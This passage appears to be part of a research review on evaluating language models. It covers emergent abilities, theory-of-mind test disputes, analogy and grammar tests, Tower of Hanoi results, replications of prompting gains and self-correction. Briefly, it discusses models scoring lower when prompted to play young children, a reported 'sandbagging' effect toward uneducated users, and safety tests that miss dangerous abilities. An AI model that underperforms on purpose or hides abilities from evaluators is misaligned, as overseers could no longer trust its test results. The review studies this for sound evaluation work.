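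Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined what changes inside models. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. On a task that requires repeating a sequence from earlier in the prompt, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

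The probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low for much of training and then shot up between two saved copies of the model. At the same moment, several attention heads began to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. When the researchers put the later copy's attention patterns into the earlier copy, they recovered most of the improvement. This is strong evidence that something inside the model had changed, not just the score. However, the tasks were simple, the models were very small, and the main tests used only one prompt per task.

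In the published emergence claims, chance seems more likely to have changed the scale at which the jumps appear than to have created them all. It could account for part of the fivefold difference in compute between GPT-3's arithmetic threshold and LaMDA's. It is a poor explanation for the overall MMLU pattern, because three separate model families show the same jump.

### The debate in 2026

Reviews from this year still differ in emphasis. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, published in May, says that apparent emergence largely disappears under continuous metrics. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) both conclude that choosing the metric carefully makes scores easier to predict but leaves some irregular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on how models work internally, similarly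 says that the metric explains some reported cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations.

The last three all rely partly on Du and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The studies of random seeds provide more independent support, because they find abrupt differences under continuous measures in models that outsiders can train and inspect.

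*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Transplanting attention patterns can help answer it for small models. For the models in the original emergence claims, the corresponding experiment would require many training runs at each size, which Zhao and colleagues call prohibitively expensive.

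## Do claims that models can or cannot reason survive altered tests?

In arguments about whether language models can reason, critics tend to respond to a reported ability by altering the questions until the model fails, or to a reported inability by altering the prompt until it succeeds. In four well-known disputes, the original scores mostly held up on those particular tests, but the broader conclusions did not. The failures also soon become outdated, as models from 2025 pass most of the altered stories about beliefs that GPT-3.5 failed.

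### Did theory of mind appear in GPT models?

Theory of mind is the ability to track what others know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something the child knows is false. In one kind, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so after reading the label she should expect chocolate. In the other kind, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. When John comes back, he should look in the basket.

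In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 theory-of-mind tasks to several models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none, while GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of better language skills. After reviewers asked for changes to the tasks, the scores fell.

| Model | First version | Intermediate version | Final version |
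|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 90% | 35% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 90% | 75% |

The middle column comes from *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, which probably cites one of Kosinski's revisions. In the final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task has eight scenarios. One is the false-belief story, and three are controls in which the character should hold a *true* belief (Sam has looked inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin has told her what the bag contains). The other four are the same stories with contents and label swapped. Each scenario has one prompt about the facts and one about the belief, and a model solves the task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly.

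A model that always assumes the character is mistaken fails the controls. For GPT-3.5, revising the stories lowered the score from 90% to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it to 20%. Much of its original success therefore didn't depend on telling true beliefs from false ones.

The strict scoring rule also widens the gap between the models, as exact match does in arithmetic. If a model gets each prompt right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, then

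$$\text{share of tasks solved} = p^{16}$$

A score of 20% corresponds to a $p$ of about 90%, and a score of 75% to about 98%. These figures are rough because real errors cluster on particular stories, but GPT-4's lead on single prompts was probably much smaller than its lead on whole tasks. The rule's advantage is that a model is very unlikely to succeed by luck, since guessing between two words gets all 16 prompts right about once in 65,000 attempts.

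### Ullman's small alterations

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two stories from Kosinski's first version in four ways each, so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. GPT-3.5 still answered every time as if the character held it.

| Alteration | Probability of the old, now wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
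| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is where Mark, who moved the cat, thinks it is | 99% |

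The last alteration is the most convincing, because the story barely changes and the model needs no knowledge of labels or glass. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should think the cat is there. Ullman suggests that GPT-3.5 had learned from stories of this type that people look for things where they used to be.

The answers also depended on the exact prompt. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 continued "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". But when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, "popcorn" was the most likely word, at 58%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported "chocolate" for this prompt too, because an accidental double space before one of the sentences raised the probability of "chocolate" to 53%.

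In the final version of the paper, Kosinski replies that a few examples of failure can't show how often a model fails, and that no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent. The failures may also have causes other than a missing ability. Even an intelligent child will get a test question about regattas wrong if they have never heard of one, and GPT-3.5 may have failed because it didn't understand transparency.

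Ullman argued that a failure can matter more than many successes. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, the failure suggests that it memorised a table instead of learning to multiply, which a reported success rate of 99% would not show.

The failures don't show a complete lack of the ability, as Kosinski argues, but they are strong evidence against a general ability, as Ullman argues. The final scores support both points, since GPT-3.5 solved only a fifth of the tasks once they included controls much like Ullman's alterations.

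### When an alteration changes the task

The double space is a meaning-preserving change, so a model that fails only with the extra space has the ability but can't use it reliably. The transparent bag is a task-changing variant. Its right answer is different and requires an extra step, inferring that someone who sees a transparent bag knows what is in it. A model that fails on this variant may have a narrow ability that works only on familiar stories, or the variant may be harder for some unrelated reason.

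One way to tell these apart is to change the story a little at a time. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) did this with the transparent container in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They concluded that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees such a container recognises its contents. This supports Kosinski's suggestion about transparency.

Another way is to give the variants to people. Ullman assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would find them trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave them to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models also did poorly, as Ullman had found. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that the models still did significantly worse than the people. The variants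 are therefore harder than Ullman assumed, but their difficulty doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

Ullman's position had shifted by this point. The 2025 paper accepts that altered items can make a model "wrong for the wrong reasons", since they often also require physical reasoning or tracking more characters. Even a true but irrelevant sentence can mislead. If a story mentions that Sam cannot taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may assume the detail matters and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend including control questions for each added demand and measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

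They are equally concerned about models that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. A company can train its model on published failures, and the model then passes those items without having learned anything general. New items of the same kind only partly solve this, because the training may have covered the pattern as well as the wording. In a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, add that testers should try to rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning, as researchers on animal behaviour do.

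### A success and a failure that both misled

Strachan and colleagues also tested whether models recognise a faux pas, and the results show how a question's wording can make a model seem more or less able than it is. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer to every question of this kind is no.

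GPT-4 scored well below people, while LLaMA2-70B, generally the weakest model in the study, scored above them. But GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't give enough information to be sure. Of 349 answers from the GPT models, only two said that the speaker *had* known. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. It had been able to make the inference but hadn't committed to an answer.

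When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know, LLaMA2's high score on the original question seemed to reflect a tendency to assume that the speaker didn't know. That question had the same flaw as the test of prime numbers, where the right answer was always yes. A tester who used only the original question would have concluded that LLaMA2 was better than GPT-4 at judging what other people know.

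The new question differs slightly in meaning from the original, because a cautious reader can sensibly answer "probably not" to one and "I can't be sure" to the other. But it better measures the inference the test is meant to measure.

### Newer models on beliefs

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight alterations, in case newer models had trained on the published ones. A model earned up to one point per story, with half a point for an answer that came close or that the model corrected when asked to explain it.

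| Model | Ten stories from five of the alterations | Four stories with a moved object in transparent containers, or *on* them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

The first group includes transparent containers with a misleading label, so these models do seem to account for people being able to see inside. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the remaining four stories are hard without a mental picture of the room. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu returns. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and said that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer is that Adu would notice the flower at once, but someone might well go straight to where they left it. People also failed on half of Ullman's alterations, so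 a model's score of zero on these stories is hard to interpret without human scores.

Comparing Claude with and without reasoning suggests that reasoning helps mainly with robustness. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake would believe a label over his own memory of filling the box, then corrected its answer when asked "Why?" The reasoning version answered correctly on the first attempt.

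Reasoning can also strengthen a bias. De Haan and colleagues cite another study's results on a reworded version of the Sally-Anne test. GPT-4o got 38.5% of false-belief questions and 80.5% of true-belief questions right. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 100% and 36%, so it would have looked perfect on a test with only false-belief questions. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows why Kosinski's controls were needed.

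Other recent tests require models to *use* beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models move people and objects between rooms until the characters held specified beliefs, such as Ava wrongly thinking that Liam is in the lobby. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Each goal appeared in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, with different names and objects but the same logic. GPT-5's success rate varied more between settings than people's did. The comparison with people isn't exact, because people used a visual click-and-drag display and the models used text.

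*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The model played the employee against an algorithm that adapted to its choices. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 earned an average payoff of 18.5, far less than people. When prompted to predict the employer's move first, it earned 27.8, which was not significantly different from people. GPT-5 earned a similar 26.6 without this instruction, and it did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors.

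But a higher payoff doesn't prove better prediction. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff also rose with the new prompt, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less often than chance. Groups whose players switched between their two options more often had higher payoffs, so part of the gain may have come from less repetitive play.

Smaller models still do much worse. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models with downloadable weights and found that only 14 reliably adjusted their answers to what a character knew. The most accurate got 74.5% of passages right, about the same as GPT-3 in earlier work.

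*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), a survey, still describes the best models as matching people on many of these tests but brittle under simple changes. It also describes an experiment on two models of about 7 billion parameters that may explain some of this brittleness. Researchers could read from each model's internal state both what was true in a story and what the character believed. The signal for what was true was fairly stable, but the signal for the character's belief shifted with changes to the prompt that shouldn't have mattered. Altering the models' activity along the directions that carried these signals also changed their answers, so the signals probably help produce those answers.

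### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

The second claim of ability concerns analogies. In a letter-string problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way. The answer is i j k m, because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of their tests, which also included number patterns, word analogies and analogies between stories. They gave GPT-3 no solved examples and described its ability as emergent.

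The ordinary alphabet and puzzles based on it appear very often in training data, so critics changed the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins x, l, k, w, b, and x l k changes to x l w, then l k w should change to l k b. The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but the letters don't usually appear in this order in training data.

Hodel and West tried this in *Response* (2023), along with problems in the normal alphabet that skip more letters at each step. GPT-3 solved few of either, while people continued to do well. Lewis and Mitchell followed with a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which used several rearranged alphabets and one made of symbols. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives their average scores:

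| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People (136 participants) | 75.3% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% |

A failure with a new alphabet could mean that a model can't make analogies, or only that it can't work with the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell therefore added comprehension checks, in which the model had to name the letter before or after a given one. They took the idea from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), whose *Reasoning or Reciting?* is the main study of such counterfactual variants.

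Wu and colleagues changed an assumption behind each of 11 familiar tasks and kept the reasoning as similar as possible. In one, the model has to add in base nine, where 25 + 36 is 62, not 61. GPT-4 and the other models they tested usually did better than chance on the changed tasks. That is evidence of some general skill, because a model that had only memorised base-ten sums would get almost none of the base-nine ones right. But the models did much worse than on the ordinary tasks, which suggests that part of their ordinary score comes from familiarity. The size of the drop doesn't show exactly how much, since people who can add in base nine are also slower and less accurate at it than in base ten.

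Comprehension checks help, but they don't make the original and altered tasks equally hard. A model can name the letter after k when that is the only question and still lose its place when it has to find several letters and apply a rule to them. Webb, Holyoak and Lu made this argument in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), saying that the altered problems require precise counting through an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved these problems about as well as people did.

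One of Hodel and West's own results fits this explanation. GPT-3 did better on problems that only required removing a repeated letter or rearranging the given ones, without finding a new letter in the alphabet. But running code changes the system under test, and people managed without it. The reply shows that GPT-4 could work out the rule but couldn't apply it reliably by itself.

The counting explanation works less well for the number patterns, which are grids with one cell missing, normally at the bottom right. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), moving the gap to another cell lowered the GPT models' scores but made little difference to people. The altered grids need no extra counting and no invented alphabet, so the drop is better evidence that the models' skill was narrow.

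These scores come from models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Claude 3 had already reached the human level in 2024 on a related task described in the same review, turning relations between words into strings of symbols, although GPT-4 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model had not.

### Nested grammar: practice for people, none for models

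Tests behind claims that a model can't do something have often given the model less help than the people it was compared with. In the sentence "The dogs that the farmer near the barns feeds are hungry", "feeds" has to agree with "farmer", although "dogs" and "barns" are plural. Lakretz and colleagues found that language models did worse than chance on the inner verb in some sentences of this kind, while people did better. This seemed to show that models couldn't handle clauses nested inside other clauses.

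Andrew Lampinen (2022), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, pointed out that the people in the earlier study had received instructions and training before the test, while the models had received only the bare sentences. Lampinen tested DeepMind's Chinchilla with a few example sentences before each item, much less material than the human training contained. With this prompt, Chinchilla consistently outperformed the people and coped with sentences nested more deeply than any they had seen.

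The sentences and the right answers stayed the same, so the result contradicts the claim of inability. The examples probably showed the model which kind of sentence was coming, much as practice does for people, rather than teaching it the task. A handful of sentences can't teach a model English agreement, and a model that had merely copied the position of the right noun should have failed when the nesting became deeper.

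Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started. Comparing untrained people with unprompted models might therefore have shown no human advantage on those sentences. The original scores were still correct for sentences given without a prompt, but they were a poor basis for judging what the models could learn to represent. Chinchilla is also now several generations old.

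### The Illusion of Thinking

The other claim that models cannot reason attracted far more attention. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty. On the hardest versions, accuracy collapsed both with and without reasoning, however much computation the models used.

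The models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list when $p$ = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

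A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would therefore appear to lose the ability somewhere between 8 and 12 disks, even though its reasoning does not change. This is another instance of the exact-match problem, and here the answer roughly doubles in length with each extra disk.

Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the longest solutions don't fit within the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, models succeeded with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. Lawsen later said the paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the change of format still raises a question about what the puzzle measures.

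Asking for a program is a task-changing variant, and probably an easier one. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may have memorized it. A correct program shows that the model can produce a method, while the original test measures whether it can carry out the method for hundreds of steps without error. The Apple team also tried putting the method in the prompt, but this didn't prevent the collapse. Their result is therefore better evidence of unreliable execution than of a failure to find a plan.

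Output limits can't explain all of the decline either. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the original models deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves, which is only about 2,500 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move. In the paper's re-run, the models had to give the solution in small steps, so that no single answer had to be long, and they still ran into trouble at around eight disks.

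*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also re-ran the River Crossing test and overturned the original result. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The original test included these unsolvable cases and counted them as failures. When the re-run used only solvable puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

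All these experiments used models from the first half of 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between moves. Those games differ from the puzzles in these experiments, but models clearly no longer fail at long series of moves in general.

### Why a success tells a tester more than a failure

In these disputes, as in the Word in Context case, one failed prompt can't establish that a model is unable to do a task, but one good success can refute that claim.

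How much a result shows depends on two probabilities. Let $e$ be the chance that a test brings out the ability if the model has it, and $f$ the chance that a model without the ability passes anyway, through memory, a hint or a lucky habit. If the tester starts out thinking that the model has the ability with probability $h$, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{has it} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{he}{he + (1-h)f}, \qquad P(\text{has it} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{h(1-e)}{h(1-e) + (1-h)(1-f)}$$

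Starting from even odds, four kinds of test give very different answers:

| Test | $e$ | $f$ | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward prompt, new items, good controls | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Awkward prompt, answers easy to guess or remember | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Prompt that suits the model, good controls | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Prompt that suits the model, no controls | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

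In the first row, a pass is nearly conclusive evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure is very weak evidence that it doesn't. In the second row, neither result is evidence either way. In the third, a failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Kosinski's remark that failures can't *prove* absence is therefore true but can mislead, because a failure can make absence very likely if the tester has good reason to think the prompt would have worked on a model with the ability.

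The cases differ mainly in which of the two probabilities was the problem. Kosinski's first version had a high $f$, because a model could pass by assuming that the character is always mistaken. The bare sentences in the grammar test had a low $e$. For the River Crossing puzzles with no solution, $e$ was zero, so failing them gave no information about the models.

One clear counterexample, however, is enough to refute a claim about reliability or generality, such as "The model tracks beliefs in every ordinary story", while even a thousand successes leave some doubt. Ullman's eight alterations were therefore a fair challenge to the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general theory of mind, though they left open whether it had some more limited ability.

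### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers test new models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. If the model fails, they may release it with fewer safeguards. The failed test then serves as evidence that the model *cannot* do something, and claims of that kind are the hardest to support with one prompt. People who might misuse the model can also try as many prompts as they like, add tools and share whatever works.

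Small changes to the prompt reversed some failed results. GPT-4 scored below the human level on the faux pas questions, but got a perfect score when asked what was more likely. GPT-4.1's payoffs in the inspection game rose by half when it was asked to make a prediction first. In either case, a safety test that used only the first prompt would have missed an ability that any user could bring out with another sentence.

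A low score can also reflect the role that a prompt assigns. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played children aged one to six, and the older the child, the better they did on false-belief tasks. The models were following instructions, so this isn't evidence that they hide abilities on their own initiative.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If a tester wrongly concludes that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards. If the tester misses a dangerous ability, anyone who finds the right prompt may be able to use it. So it makes sense to give the model more help in a safety test than in an ordinary benchmark, such as solved examples, room to reason, suitable tools and perhaps practice on similar tasks. This help makes it harder to tell whether the model has the ability unaided,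 but if the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

Before relying on a model's failure, a developer should also estimate $e$. The developer can run the same test on a model known to have a harmless version of the ability, or train a copy of the new model to have one, and see whether the test detects it. The developer can also have people or a program try to solve every item, which would have exposed the impossible River Crossing puzzles before anyone counted them as model failures.

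## Do gains credited to prompting methods and training survive a fair baseline?

To test whether a method raises a model's ability, researchers compare the model's scores with and without the method. The score without it is the baseline, and if that is too low, the method looks better than it is. With fairer baselines, several well-known gains from prompting have disappeared and many gains from training have shrunk, although some training methods still raise scores substantially.

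### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions in a test. With a plain prompt, the scoring program can't find the answer in a quarter of the model's replies, so the model scores 45%. A new method's prompt helps the model solve slightly more questions and also tells it where to put the answer.

| Prompt | Questions solved | Replies the program can read | Score |
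|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Plain, with an instruction on where to put the answer | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| New method | 62% | 100% | 62% |

A paper that compares only the first and last rows will report a gain of 17 points, or 38% in relative terms. The method itself adds 2 of those points, and the other 15 come from an instruction that the baseline could have included too.

Trying many versions of the new prompt and only one of the old has a similar effect. Suppose that researchers add 11 different phrases to a prompt and none of them makes any difference. If the model gets half of 100 questions right on average and luck affects each version independently, the best version will score about

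$$0.5 + 1.59\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.58$$

That looks like a gain of 8 points over a single run of the plain prompt. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), a researcher's blog post, warns that this kind of tuning can easily leak the test set into a paper's results. Researchers now usually publish their final prompts, but that doesn't show how many others they tried.

### Five claims about prompts

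Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, re-tested five published claims on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They used 750 questions, 150 from each of five reasoning benchmarks, and checked every one by hand because benchmarks contain many faulty questions. Punctuation problems alone affected 10.9% of questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They ran the tests between 6 and 17 June 2024.

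Four of the claims are about ways to raise scores. The fifth is that models answer less accurately when the user seems uneducated, an effect its discoverers called sandbagging.

| Claim | What the prompt adds | Original result | Average change in the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step" | Average improvement of 35.93% | 0 points ($p = 0.80$) |
| ExpertPrompting | An instruction to answer as an expert | Better answers 48.5% of the time | +1 point ($p = 0.21$) |
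| EmotionPrompt | A phrase such as "This is very important to my career" | Relative improvement of 115% | +1 point ($p = 0.74$) |
| Re-Reading | The question a second time | Average gains of 2.5 to 2.7 points | Significant gains for Llama 3 only |
| Sandbagging | A biography of a very educated or very uneducated user | Lower accuracy for the uneducated user | −1 point for both |

With all six models pooled, the prompt "Let's think step by step" raised scores most on the arithmetic questions, by 2.78 points, which was not significant ($p = 0.18$). Results for single models varied more. Llama 3 70B gained 8.67 points on CommonsenseQA and lost 11.33 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps. Only the loss was significant, and with 30 combinations of model and benchmark, one or two should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

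The test compared 4,500 answers with each technique to 4,500 without it, so it should have detected a true average gain of much more than 2 points. For a single model, with 750 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, a gain has to be around 4 points to count as significant.

With Re-Reading, both Llama 3 models improved significantly, probably by 8 or 9 points judging from the test statistics, while no other model gained more than 2. Vaugrante and colleagues call this a partial replication because the original researchers had also reported gains for GPT-3.5. But those gains averaged only 2.7 points, too few for this test to detect reliably in one model. A later paper, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), also favours the original claim. It reports consistent gains from repeating the whole prompt, across a range of models and benchmarks, as long as the model doesn't reason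 before answering. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step thinking, repetition made little difference. One plausible explanation for the gains is that these models process text from left to right, so they can use the end of the question to interpret its beginning only in the second copy.

### Recalculating EmotionPrompt

Before running any experiments, Vaugrante and colleagues found that EmotionPrompt's headline figure was based on the best of the 11 emotional phrases tested. Averaged over all 11, the published scores give a relative improvement of 4.42% on the BIG-Bench tasks, compared with the claimed 115%, and 2.58% over all the paper's benchmarks.

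This is stronger evidence against the original claim than the re-run, because it uses the original models, questions and answers. The percentage is also large partly because it measures relative change, which exaggerates changes from a low starting score. For example, a rise from 2% to 6% is a 200% improvement but only 4 percentage points.

### Do the other re-runs refute the original claims?

Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that their study is a conceptual replication. They used different questions from the original work, and mostly different models, so the study tests whether the gains generalise but can't show that the original scores were wrong.

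In two cases the re-runs also measured something different from the original studies. The ExpertPrompting study compared the quality of answers, including how helpful they were, while the re-run counted correct answers. The sandbagging study used TruthfulQA, where a model can please a user by repeating a popular misconception, while the re-run used arithmetic problems, which offer fewer chances to do that.

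Another explanation for the chain-of-thought result is that newer models often reason step by step without being asked, so the comparison is partly between reasoning and longer reasoning. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters with the plain prompt and 931 with "Let's think step by step", and its accuracy hardly changed. Vaugrante and colleagues also had the plain prompt tell models to write the final answer after four hash signs, so that a program could find it. This instruction makes the baseline fairer, but it also implies that something should come before the answer.

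If a model already reasons without being asked, the lack of a gain from adding a sentence that asks it to reason shows that the sentence is unnecessary, not that reasoning doesn't help. This matters for the claim that chain-of-thought prompting is emergent, because that claim is about the performance gap between two prompts. Later training can close the gap by improving the baseline, which makes the method seem to have stopped working even though the models reason better than before.

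GPT-3.5 is a partial test of this explanation, because it often answers without reasoning unless asked. It benefited more than GPT-4o, but not significantly. The journal version of the study, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), adds two older open models, BLOOM and Vicuna, and a sixth technique, in which the model rewords the question before answering it. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) introduced that technique and reported gains across diverse reasoning tasks. Again, almost none of the differences in the journal version were significant.

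The older models weaken but don't remove the objection that only recent training hides the gains. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may also have learned to explain its answers. BLOOM is a weak model, and the original claim already held that weak models gain nothing from chain-of-thought prompts. A better test would run the original questions on the GPT-3 models used in the original experiments.

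*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, August 2026) suggests that whether prompting techniques still help newer models depends on the model family. The researchers partly replicated earlier work on prompts for writing Python functions. They gave 218 tasks to an older and a newer model from each of three families, and ran the code to see if it worked. Structured prompts, such as those with solved examples or requests for reasoning, did little for the newer GPT model and sometimes made it worse. Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from solved examples, and from a version of chain-of-thought that also shows the model some incorrect reasoning. The Mistral results were mixed, and harder to interpret because the newer model was far larger (123 billion parameters against 7 billion).

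Researchers rarely use shared materials for comparisons like this one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* surveys tests of methods that send a model a series of prompts, and reports that these tests use a great variety of benchmarks and models. Two papers can therefore report gains for two methods that readers cannot compare.

### Self-correction and the first prompt

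Self-correction is a prompting method in which the model answers, reviews its answer for mistakes, and then answers again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined several reported gains from self-correction and found a different unfair comparison behind each.

In the clearest case, the model must write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and its score is the share it includes. The original first prompt didn't clearly require all the words, but in the review step the model was told to find the missing ones. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, then added an instruction to write a paragraph that includes all of the words.

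| | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Re-run with the original prompts | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| Re-run with a clearer first prompt | 81.8% | 75.1% |

The gain from self-correction shrinks from 23 points to 8 in the re-run, and becomes a loss of almost 7 when the prompt states the task clearly. The clearer prompt alone, with one request to the model, also scores more than 20 points higher than self-correction with the original prompt, which takes seven requests.

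On reasoning tasks, the problem was that earlier researchers had used the answer key. Their program checked each answer and asked for a correction only if it was wrong. Suppose that a model starts with accuracy $a$, fixes a wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

With the answer key, $b$ is zero, so the score can't fall. Without it, a model that starts at 75.8%, as GPT-3.5 does on CommonsenseQA, has to be at least three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to keep its score from falling.

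| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Up to two corrections, with answer key | Two corrections, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Guessing alone would produce most of the gain to 89.7%. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed among the remaining options whenever the program rejected its answer would fix half of its mistakes in two tries and score about 88%.

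A third comparison gives both methods the same number of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Huang and colleagues repeated a debate experiment on all 1,319 GSM8K questions, where the original had used 100. Two rounds of debate among three copies took nine responses per question and scored 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

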